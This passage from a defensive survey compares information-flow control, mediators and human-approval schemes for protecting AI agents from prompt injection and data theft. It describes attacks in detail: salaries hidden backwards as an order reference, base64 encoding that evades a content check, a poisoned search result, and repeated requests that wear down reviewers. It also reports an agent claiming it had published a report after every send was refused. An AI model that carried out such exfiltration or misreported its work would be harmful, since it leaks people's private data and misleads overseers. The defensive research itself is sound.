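A company can slow the spread of sensitive-data labels by dividing work among several agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without running a language model. In most of their experiments, each task had 20 tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data, and any agent that received sensitive data stayed labeled from then on. They used the share of calls that brought in sensitive data, or ran after the agent had received some, as a proxy for lost work.

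The spread was smallest when agents could pass results directly to whichever agent needed them. Routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points when four of the 20 calls were sensitive, because the coordinator collected every agent's labels. Using more agents reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced it. No arrangement stopped the spread, even when every agent had exactly the connections its task needed.

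Another approach is to work out which inputs affected the model's answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 method that looks for a small set of messages that would lead the model to much the same answer. The model then answers again from those messages alone, so the new answer needs only their labels.

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, instead keeps labelled text away from the model that chooses the tool calls, so that the model's output doesn't pick up the labels.

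### FIDES: hiding results in variables

FIDES, built at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels. The *integrity* label is either trusted or untrusted. The *confidentiality* label can be a list of the people who may read the data. When the system combines several pieces, the result is trusted only if every piece was, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

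Before a tool call runs, the host can check two rules:

- If the call is consequential, the model must have chosen it from trusted information alone.
- If the call sends data out, everyone who will receive the data must be on its list of readers.

With these rules alone, an agent could do little after reading its first email. FIDES gets around this by storing restricted data in variables. The *planner*, the model that chooses the calls, sees a variable's name but not its contents. The process has four steps:

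1. A tool returns a result, with a label on each field.
2. If a field's label is more restrictive than that of the planner's context, the host stores the field and shows the planner only a name, such as `#mail_1.body`. The planner reads the other fields as usual.
3. The planner can use that name as an argument in a later call. The host fills in the contents just before the call and checks their labels.
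4. If a task requires reading the contents, the planner sends the variable and a question to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. The host stores the answer in a new variable with the combined labels of everything that model received.

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between a planning model and a quarantined one. FIDES adds the labels and hides a result from the planner only if reading it would restrict what the planner can do next.

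This design can recover the reply to the supplier. Suppose the manager types the supplier's address and asks the assistant to answer the latest message from that address.

1. The planner calls `read_inbox` and picks out the message by its sender's address, which a mail server can authenticate. The host hides the body in `#mail_1.body` and labels it untrusted. Its readers are the manager and the supplier, since both already have the message.
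2. The planner asks the quarantined model to draft an answer to `#mail_1.body`. The host stores the draft in `#draft_1` with the same labels.
3. The planner calls `send_email` with the typed address and `#draft_1` as the body. The company's policy requires a trusted recipient but lets the body depend on untrusted text, and the supplier is on the draft's list of readers. The host sends the email.

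An instruction hidden in the supplier's message could corrupt the text of the draft. It couldn't add a recipient, because the planner never reads the message, and it couldn't put other people's mail in the draft, because the quarantined model received none. If the planner had also passed the salary file to that model, the supplier would no longer be on the draft's list of permitted readers, and the host would block the email.

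The two-bit rule also blocked the task of comparing salaries with pay data on the web. FIDES can do this task too if the manager names the web pages. The salary table stays in a variable, so the planner writes the web addresses without having seen any salaries, and the quarantined model makes the comparison.

"Deal with anything that needs doing" is harder, because the planner needs information about the mail before it can choose a call. FIDES lets it query the quarantined model for an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the planner requests a yes or no on whether any email contains a meeting request. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model fill in a calendar entry that the planner never sees. The answer is still untrusted, but one bit is too small to hold an attacker's instructions. An attacker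 could still cause an unwanted meeting, but a company can decide to accept that risk.

### What FIDES blocked and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and 21 succeeded against FIDES because its planner could still open a variable and read the attacker's text. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore blocked the attacks, and the variables were there to reduce how much of the agent's legitimate work the checks also blocked.

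| Legitimate tasks completed | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The simple averages of the three rows are 84%, 42% and 50%. The checks lowered the ordinary agent's average by 42 percentage points, and hiding data in variables recovered about 8 of them. In the travel tasks, using variables lowered the score. The ordinary agent lost nothing there because the policy allowed most travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, while GPT-4o often mixed up the variables.

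The gap narrowed with a better model, OpenAI's o1. FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the ordinary agent with the checks off, and 16% more when both had the checks on. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so the trouble with variables is probably smaller now, though the policy would still block the same calls.

The labels in this test were better than a company could expect to have, because the team marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company has to label its data before it has seen the attacks. The team also left restricted answers out of the tested version, so the test didn't measure how well those work. FIDES controls only data that moves directly into a call, so an outsider may still learn something from which calls the agent makes.

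### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the data

The FIDES planner chooses each call after seeing the result of the last one, even if that result is only a variable's name. In CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, the planning model writes a complete program before any tool runs. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, who built an extension to CaMeL, explain how it works:

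1. The planning model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy function that checks the arguments and their labels and either allows or denies the call.

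Suppose the accountant has asked for a corrected March figure and the manager tells the assistant to send it. The program could look like this, with the accountant's address taken from the manager's request:

```
question = read_inbox(sender=accountant)
table    = read_file("salaries_march")
figure   = ask_quarantined("Find the figure requested",
                           question, table)
send_email(to=accountant, body=figure)
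```

The four steps are fixed before the interpreter opens the accountant's message, so nothing in the message can add a fifth. `figure` comes from both the message and the salary table, so the accountant must be a permitted reader of both. If the company has listed the accountant as a reader of the salary table, the email goes out. A hidden instruction could at worst put the wrong part of the table into `figure`, but the accountant is allowed to read the whole table. The two-bit rule would have blocked this reply, as would splitting the assistant into a reader and a sender.

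A fixed program isn't enough by itself. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example in which the program reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address and sends a message to that address. An attacker who can post in the channel can supply a false address, and the program will send the message to it without any change to its steps. CaMeL can stop this because it labels the address as coming from the channel, and the policy function can require a trusted recipient.

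Labels also have to cover the conditions under which a step runs. *SPA* (2026) is a related design that keeps labels from one request to the next. It gives each step the labels of the data it uses and of any loop it belongs to. If a step runs once for each email in the inbox, it gets the inbox's labels even if its arguments come from the manager. SPA also checks labels before displaying anything, which is useful because the Copilot Cowork attack sent data out through a displayed message.

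Because the whole program exists before the first call, a company can also check it in advance. Rejecting a program at this stage avoids leaving a task half done. CaMeLoT checks programs with a model checker, a tool that searches all the paths a program could take for one that breaks a rule. It could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The other six depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

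### How much work CaMeL loses

Other teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo with varying results. Nikolaou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 legitimate tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version completed 29 of the 97, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. The result depends on the model and on how each team connected CaMeL to the benchmark, so relying on one published figure is risky.

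Most of CaMeL's loss in completed tasks seems to come from its policies, not from planning in advance. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tests CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without its policies and 4 to 6 with them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports that turning on the policies halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes.

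The policies caused that loss without any measurable benefit in Zhou and colleagues' standard tests, because every model resisted every attack without them. The researchers therefore used their own system, ELBA, to create the worst case by making any agent that read an attack obey it. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none of 735 per model succeeded with them. Someone who trusts the newest models to resist injection will see only the loss in ordinary tests, because the policies help when a model fails to resist.

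In ELBA, the agent writes a short program, reads the results and then writes the next one, rather than writing a complete program at the start. A type checker rejects any program that could act outside the permitted operations. When the agent reads untrusted data, the system restricts what it may do next. The agent can also hand the reading to a sub-agent and receive the answer in a sealed variable, much as in FIDES. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but took about three times as long to run.

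Planning in advance becomes harder as tasks become less predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer, where the planner has to allow for whatever might appear on the screen. Plans in its main version averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The payroll assistant's monthly routine would make a short program, but "deal with anything that needs doing" would require a branch for every kind of message that might arrive.

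### ChainCaps: listing where each value may still go

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels each value with the set of destinations it may still reach. A destination is an operation limited to a particular place, such as sending to one web address or writing to one folder. ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so a company can add it without changing either.

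The company first assigns a set to each source of data. B(*x*) is the set belonging to a value *x*. Two rules then apply.

The *transfer rule* applies when a tool *t* uses values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ to produce a new value *y*:

B(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ B(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ B(*x*ₖ)

The sign ∩ means that only destinations in all the sets remain. Pass(*t*) is the largest set of destinations the company allows for anything tool *t* produces.

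The proxy applies the *sink rule* before a call that sends, writes or runs something. It works out which destination the call needs and allows the call only if every value that contributed to the arguments has that destination in its set.

In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent preparing an executive summary reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches pay benchmarks from the web, summarises them together and emails the summary to a distribution list. Suppose the company allows salaries to appear only on the user's screen.

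| Set | Show to user | Email to list | Send in web request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | yes | no | no |
| Pay benchmarks | yes | yes | yes |
| Pass for the summarising tool | yes | yes | yes |
| **Summary** (in all three) | yes | no | no |

Sending the email requires "email to list", which is missing from the summary's set, so the proxy blocks it. The user can still see the summary on screen. Asking the agent to translate or shorten the summary first wouldn't help, because each step can remove destinations from the set but can't add any. So if the proxy allows a call, every source that contributed to it allowed that destination from the start. Jiang and colleagues prove this for all chains of calls, provided nobody grants an exception.

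Sets can express policies that the two flags can't. For example, the payroll company could let salaries go to the accountant and the auditor, and pension records only to the pension provider. With *m* destinations there are 2ᵐ possible sets, so a system that gives each value a single label would need 2ᵐ labels to cover them all. For ten destinations that is 1,024 labels, whereas a set needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

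Like any other system, however, ChainCaps can't tell which part of the model's context led to a sentence. It therefore keeps one set for the whole context, narrows it each time the model reads something, and applies it to everything the model writes. Once the assistant has read the salary file, even an unrelated thank-you note may go only where salaries may go. ChainCaps is thus more precise than the two flags about destinations, but not about which data went into a message. Resetting the context's set between tasks reduced false blocks on difficult legitimate tasks from 45% to 20%. As with the two flags, a reset is safe only if the old text also leaves the context.

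### How well ChainCaps works, and with which tool descriptions

Jiang and colleagues wrote 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks and 26 legitimate. They ran each task three times on five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Without ChainCaps, attacks succeeded in 25–68% of runs, depending on the model. With it, they succeeded in 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the legitimate tasks. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call. The attacks focus on the failures that ChainCaps is meant to prevent, so the 25–68% range is higher than a company should expect in ordinary use.

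Some of the remaining attacks moved data where the proxy couldn't track it. An agent could write a script to a file and run it later, or pass data from one command to another inside a shell. The proxy detects the call that starts the shell but not what happens inside it. Jiang and colleagues suggest monitoring these cases at the operating system or network level.

The quality of the tool descriptions mattered far more than the speed of the proxy or the choice of model. Someone has to describe what data each tool returns, where it can send data, and what its output may be used for. A separate test compared three ways of writing these descriptions.

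| Tool descriptions | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive descriptions let most attacks through and broke half of the legitimate work. The checklist restored most of the protection and all of the legitimate work, which is encouraging for a company without experts. These descriptions are a longer inventory than the two-bit rule needs, so there are more places to make a mistake.

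Jiang and colleagues also compared ChainCaps with FIDES and with PFI, a system that isolates tool calls from one another. On recorded runs of GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the attack runs, FIDES 16.1% and PFI 10.1%. However, they modelled the basic ideas of FIDES and PFI rather than running the systems themselves. Their model of FIDES gives each value a single label and leaves out the lists of readers, which work much like sets of destinations. The comparison is evidence that sets catch more than single labels do, but it doesn't show that ChainCaps is better than the complete FIDES.

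### NeuroTaint: detecting influence without copying

FIDES, CaMeL and ChainCaps all assume that a model's output depends on everything the model read. This is safe, but it blocks many harmless calls. Searching outgoing messages for copied text would block fewer, but would miss attacks that leave no copied text. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent searches the web and normally passes the results to a tool that runs code. A poisoned search result tells it to upload the results to an outside site first. The upload contains the agent's research and none of the attacker's wording, even though the attacker's text caused it.

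Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for such influence in the log of a finished run:

1. It records where each piece of outside text entered and keeps that record with any notes the agent saves, so it can follow the text into later sessions.
2. For each sensitive call, it looks in the arguments for text that is copied from an outside source or close to it in meaning. It compares long documents passage by passage, because one hostile paragraph hardly affects the overall meaning of a long page.
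3. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the outside text had been a neutral placeholder. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the text influenced the call.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, outside text was meant to reach or influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of these cases, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 score of 0.928. Their version of FIDES had an F1 score of 0.522. In the 40 cases that NeuroTaint could detect only by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, it found 92.5%, while their version of FIDES found 42.5%.

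These figures are weak evidence of how well FIDES works as a defence. Cai and colleagues treat it as a detector that raises an alarm when a known path leads from an outside source to a sensitive tool. The real FIDES blocks calls that *might* depend on untrusted text, so by design it blocks some calls that no untrusted text reached. It should also stop the poisoned search. If the planner had read the search result, its context would be untrusted, and a policy that treats the upload as consequential would refuse it. The FIDES baseline raised no alarm in any of the 80 scenarios from four of the frameworks, which suggests a setup problem. On two older benchmarks labelled by other teams, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same.

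NeuroTaint works only after the run, so it can't stop an email from going out. Its third step also relies on a language model's judgement, so its results are a poor basis for a guarantee. It is more useful for investigating an incident or reviewing calls that a strict rule has blocked. If outside text had no influence on most of the blocked calls, the company's labels are probably too broad.

### When finer labels are worth the work

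Finer labels let a blocked task proceed only if the planner can choose its tool calls without reading the restricted data. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by this criterion and found that the next step depended on the contents of a tool result in 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. In one banking task, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Labels can't distinguish those instructions from a prompt injection unless someone has already decided to trust the file.

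A company can sort its own tasks the same way before building anything. It could run the two-bit rule for a few weeks, save the blocked calls, and count how many had a recipient and an action that the user had already named. FIDES or CaMeL could recover much of the lost work if the payroll manager mostly asks for replies to particular people, but little if the manager mostly says "deal with anything that needs doing". The company would still have to pay for the extra model calls and maintain the labels.

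Sets of destinations suit an agent that handles several kinds of private data that may go to different people. The proxy is small, at about 1,200 lines of Python for ChainCaps, and most of the work is deciding who may receive each kind of data and keeping those decisions up to date. A company whose files already have accurate access lists has done much of this work, but one whose staff can all open everything would have to start from nothing. For an assistant that writes to two outside organisations, a fixed list of recipients would take less work.

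Finer labels can also block work that the two-bit rule allows. For example, ChainCaps and FIDES (with both of its rules in force) would block emailing the salary file to the new auditor until someone adds the auditor to the people allowed to receive salary data.

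## Allowing legitimate messages through approval and release

Session rules and labels both block some email that the company wants to send, so whoever runs them has to make exceptions. A careless exception lets the theft through too. A *release* is a deliberate, recorded exception that lets restricted data out. Security researchers also call this declassification. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites earlier work that sorts release policies by what information goes out, who may release it, where and when. Choosing "always allow" for `send_email` limits none of these and leaves the payroll assistant as exposed as it was before the rule.

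### What the approver can see

Suppose the assistant has read the morning's mail, including a message from a supplier asking which day to deliver. The two-bit rule now blocks `send_email`, so the host passes the reply to an approver, which may be a person or a program.

Suppose also that an attacker controls the supplier's mailbox. A prompt injection in the message causes the assistant to open the salary file and hide three salaries in its reply. It writes each one backwards and presents them as an order reference: "Tuesday suits us. Order reference 0214 5893 0144."

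| The approver sees | What this can reveal | Likely decision on this reply |
|---|---|---|
| the destination | an unfamiliar address | approve, because the supplier is a known contact |
| the exact content | salaries in plain view | approve, because the reference looks ordinary |
| the content and its origin | a source that the task didn't need | refuse, because a delivery date has nothing to do with salaries |

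The origin can only be a list of everything the assistant had read beforehand, for the same reason that labels spread. The list is useful when it has two sources but not when it has forty, which is a good reason to give the assistant one task per session.

### A mediator that approved destinations

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested programs as approvers. Their coding agent did small jobs on a software project, some of which ended with uploading a status report to an approved service. In the attack runs, the agent read text telling it to do something harmful, such as adding a secret to the upload. They compared five set-ups:

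- **No defence.**
- **Guard:** a program checks each proposed call, including the destination of a web request but not its content.
- **Sandbox:** the agent's tools run without network access and can't change protected files.
- **Mediator:** the guard and sandbox are both on, and a program outside the sandbox sends any request whose destination the guard approves.
- **Mediator with line check:** the mediator also searches the content for lines copied from sensitive files.

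Singh and Srinivasa ran every task twice, first with a small set of tasks and then with a larger one. A run counted as harmful if a secret reached either of two test servers, the agent contacted the unapproved server, or a protected file changed. They judged this from the requests the servers received and the files left behind, because a defence's log can record a block while the data gets out another way.

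| Set-up | Harmful attack runs, small set | Legitimate runs completed, small set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Legitimate runs completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Mediator with line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

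The sandbox prevented all the harm, but every legitimate run that needed an upload failed. The mediator allowed those uploads, but it also delivered secrets because the attacker had told the agent to send them to the approved service. The sandbox couldn't stop this because the mediator's requests never passed through it.

### Checks on the content

For the line check, the mediator listed every non-comment line of at least eight characters in the sensitive files and refused any request that contained any of them. This stopped both leaks in the small set. In the larger set, one attack got past the check in both runs by sending a secret's value without the name in front of it. In a separate test, the agent sent the file in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and the check missed it both times. The backwards salaries would also get through, because they wouldn't match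 any listed line.

The detector the researchers used to measure leaks also missed three encoded ones in that test. They found these only by decoding the received requests afterwards.

The same test included a session rule under which the host refused all web requests and shell commands once the agent had opened a sensitive file by name. Nothing leaked, but in legitimate runs the host also refused all ten of these calls that the agent made after reading a sensitive file.

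SafeAgents, a more elaborate guard, also missed the encoded file. It scans each call and passes some of the suspicious ones to a model acting as judge. In an 80-run follow-up by Singh and Srinivasa, the encoded file got out in both of its runs with the mediator on, and the judge never received those calls. In 12 other runs, the judge returned no usable verdict, probably because it reached its 256-token limit, and the researchers left those runs unscored.

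The strictest check was an exact-format contract. The mediator would send only four fixed texts, made from a status line, an optional encoded copy of a public file and an optional final line break. This blocked both attack runs and both legitimate ones. In the legitimate runs, the agent had typed a backslash and the letter n where the contract required a real line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent said it had published the report. A host should therefore tell the user about refusals directly instead of relying on the agent to do so.

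A looser contract accepted several ways of writing a line break, then decoded the attached copy and compared it with the public file. It blocked both attacks and allowed both legitimate uploads. Singh and Srinivasa designed this contract after seeing why the exact version had failed, and it covers only one fixed message.

These are small experiments with one agent, one locally run model and attacks that didn't adapt to the defences. The small set had only one legitimate upload task, so the sandbox's 6 of 8 reflects two failures of the same task. Zero harmful runs in 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19% on those tasks, and zero in 36 with up to 8%. The results show that approving a destination isn't enough when an attacker can choose what goes there, but they don't show that any commercial product has this flaw, because the researchers built the mediator themselves.

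The payroll company could use a contract for routine replies. Suppose the host allows only "Delivery on [date] suits us", with the date taken from the next 20 working days. A hijacked assistant could still leak information through its choice of date, but at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits per reply, which is little more than one digit of a salary. The host would also have to limit the number of replies, because an attacker could collect a digit from each one.

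A contract can't cover free text. For free text, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to compare the proposed output with the protected records. This model doesn't see the agent's conversation, so an outsider can't use the conversation to persuade it, and the host runs the comparison whether or not the agent asks for it. In the paper's tests, 0–3.3% of sensitive items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. But the attackers were people who talked the agent into sharing too much. The paper leaves prompt injection out of its threat model, so these results don't show how well the comparison would work against a hijacked agent that disguises the data.

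### Writing an approval request

A person can recognise that a reply about delivery has no need of the salary file, provided the request shows that the assistant opened it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, propose four principles for such requests:

1. Repeat the user's original restriction word for word.
2. Show the exact action from the host's records, not the agent's description of it.
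3. State the combined effect of this action and the relevant earlier ones.
4. Link each claim to the events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

For the supplier reply, the request could look like this:

```
YOUR INSTRUCTION
"Deal with the new mail. Salary data goes only to the accountant."

PROPOSED EMAIL
To:       orders@supplier.example   (no Cc or Bcc)
Subject:  Delivery date
Body:     Tuesday suits us. Order reference 0214 5893 0144.

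WHAT THE ASSISTANT READ BEFORE WRITING IT
1. Inbox: 9 messages, 6 from outside the company    [open]
2. Company drive: salaries_march                    [open]

EFFECT
An outside company would receive text that the assistant
wrote after opening the salary file.

UNKNOWN
Where the order reference came from. A text search found
it in neither source.

[Don't send]    [Edit]    [Send this email once]
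```

The manager doesn't have to decode the number, because the salary file is enough reason to question the email and the unexplained reference is a reason to refuse it. The statement of effect reports only that the assistant opened the file first, since the host can't determine whether the email contains salaries.

The host must produce this request in a window that the agent can't write to or click. The window should show the email as plain text to prevent the kind of image leak that bypassed Notion's prompt.

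Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user lets the agent send only summary totals to an auditor. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send the auditor that file.

| Request shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
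|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| those, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, arranged by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging it better is uncertain. After adjustment, the last two versions differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

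Even with the best approval request, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions in a test where half of the requests were unsafe. A payroll manager might see only one attack in a year of honest replies, and would have less reason to look closely.

The volunteers also received correct statements of effect, which a real host would have to determine. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Blocking everything it flagged reduced the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

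### Anthropic's test of human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands. In auto mode, a classifier (a model trained to recognise risky actions) reviews them instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

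The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also became less attentive as prompts accumulated, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Asking a person to check what the classifier allowed would have added little, since the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

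This is strong evidence against asking people to approve every routine command, but weaker evidence about theft chains. The planted command was visibly dangerous on its own, whereas the last call in a read-then-send chain can look ordinary. The 13.6% therefore doesn't measure how often people would stop a chain, which would probably be harder to spot from a bare prompt than a destructive command. The testers also had none of their own data at risk, and the prompts they saw didn't show where the data came from.

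The 89% doesn't measure protection against chains either. Auto mode has some of the information needed to detect them, since it compares actions with the user's intent and checks whether code is going to a public or private repository. Anthropic also designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, attacked it with synthetic cases that included data theft. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for data theft. Its 720-attempt injection test is more relevant here than the study of testers.

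Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files before running its tests. If the program that fetches them also steals data, he doubts that any version of auto mode could detect the theft.

### Asking less often

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems that ask for approval while an agent runs. Most ask about each command or call, while a few ask about a whole plan or accept permission for the rest of the session. Anthropic's usage data support asking about plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual requests. However, a plan can't include the final text of an email, so approving the plan doesn't replace the check on outgoing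 messages.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the system asks a person to approve a call only when the labels on the data can't clear it. On AgentDojo, basic label checks cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the tasks completed. Prudentia, their version of FIDES, cut them by a factor of up to 1.9. Its planner knows the rules and tries to avoid breaking them. They counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed the person always agreed, so the test measures the person's workload, not the quality of their decisions.

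Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted text, which it then treats as trusted. If an honest email contains ten tasks, the user makes one decision instead of ten. However, a mistaken endorsement can do more harm than a mistaken approval, because an injection in the endorsed text could influence every later call, while approving one outgoing email puts only that email at risk. The user also has to judge the whole endorsed email, including text that a mail program doesn't display.

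Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a way to mark a private document as free to send. Whether private data may go out usually depends on the situation, so they prefer to have the user approve each call.

### Approval budgets, in simulation

A hijacked agent can repeat a refused request in different words until the reviewer gives in. Even a reviewer who never tires and catches 90% of harmful requests is more likely than not to approve at least one of seven.

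An *approval budget* limits this. After a fixed number of requests in a session, the host denies the rest without asking anyone. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested the idea in a simulation, with no real reviewers. They assumed that the chance of catching a harmful request is

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93ᵏ

where *L* is the average number of legitimate requests per task and *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the requests already made. With *L* = 0.6, the simulated reviewer catches 74% of harmful requests at first and 36% after ten earlier ones.

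The attacker in the table fully controls the model and tries everything in a library of attacks. Severe harm includes sending out confidential data.

| Requests allowed per task | Severe harm, reviewer alone | Legitimate tasks completed, reviewer alone | Severe harm, reviewer and strict monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 0% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% | 0% |
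| no limit | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |

A small budget helped the reviewer working alone, but even a single request left a 17.3% chance of severe harm. The strict monitor, which allowed only the actions each task needed and blocked confidential data from leaving, prevented severe harm at every budget. This result is partly built into the simulation, which used the monitor's list of permitted actions to define harm.

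Aljumaily and colleagues also ran real language models against their monitors, but never with the approval step, so the percentages in the table follow from their assumptions about reviewers. The general argument, that allowing unlimited requests favours the attacker if each has some chance of getting through, is more reliable than the numbers.

The payroll company would have to set the budget to suit its workload. A budget of two requests would stop the assistant from answering five suppliers in one morning, and an attacker could use up the requests to block legitimate replies. The budget would also reset with each session. The company could instead end the session the first time a refused request looks like an attack, since the hostile text is still in the context window.

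### One release for one message

Once the manager approves an email, the host has to make sure the assistant sends exactly that email. If the host recorded only that the manager had approved a reply to the supplier, a hijacked assistant could get a harmless draft approved and then add the salaries before sending it.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, a language for writing rules about what agents may do, prevent this with a permit that works once:

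1. The host stores each value that the agent may use, such as a draft or an address, under its own identifier. The agent can't alter a stored value.
2. When a reviewer approves a call, the host issues a permit that records the tool, the arguments and the identifiers of the stored values.
3. Before a protected call runs, the host looks for an unused permit that matches it exactly.
4. The host marks the permit as used and only then runs the tool.

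| After approval, the assistant tries to | Decision |
|---|---|
| send the approved draft to the supplier | allow |
| send an edited draft | reject |
| write the same words again and send the new copy | reject |
| send the approved draft to another address | reject |
| send the approved draft a second time | reject |

Even an identical copy is rejected because it could have come from different sources, and the manager approved the original partly because of its origin. If the manager edits the draft, the host has to issue a permit for the edited version.

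The permit counts as used even if the mail tool reports an error. The message may have gone out before the error, so an automatic retry could send it twice. The manager has to approve a second attempt.

Shivakumar and colleagues prove that the host runs each protected call only with a matching permit and never uses a permit twice. The proof assumes that calls run one at a time, that all of them pass through the monitor and that the agent can't issue permits. It doesn't cover whether the reviewer decided well.

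In Agenra, the permit is an extra condition, so a call that has one still fails if it breaks another rule. The payroll host needs a permit that lifts the two-bit rule for one email. That permit should leave every other rule in force, such as a ban on certain recipients. It would be closer to the signed, single-use tokens in ChainCaps, which Jiang and colleagues tie to one request and to the data's sources.

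Sending the approved email doesn't clear *u* or *p*, so the next reply in that session needs its own permit. The host should save each permit with the full text, the list of sources, the approver's name and the time, so someone can later check whether the company is releasing more than it meant to. The host can't recall the email or control what the supplier does with it.

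## What a session rule cannot prevent

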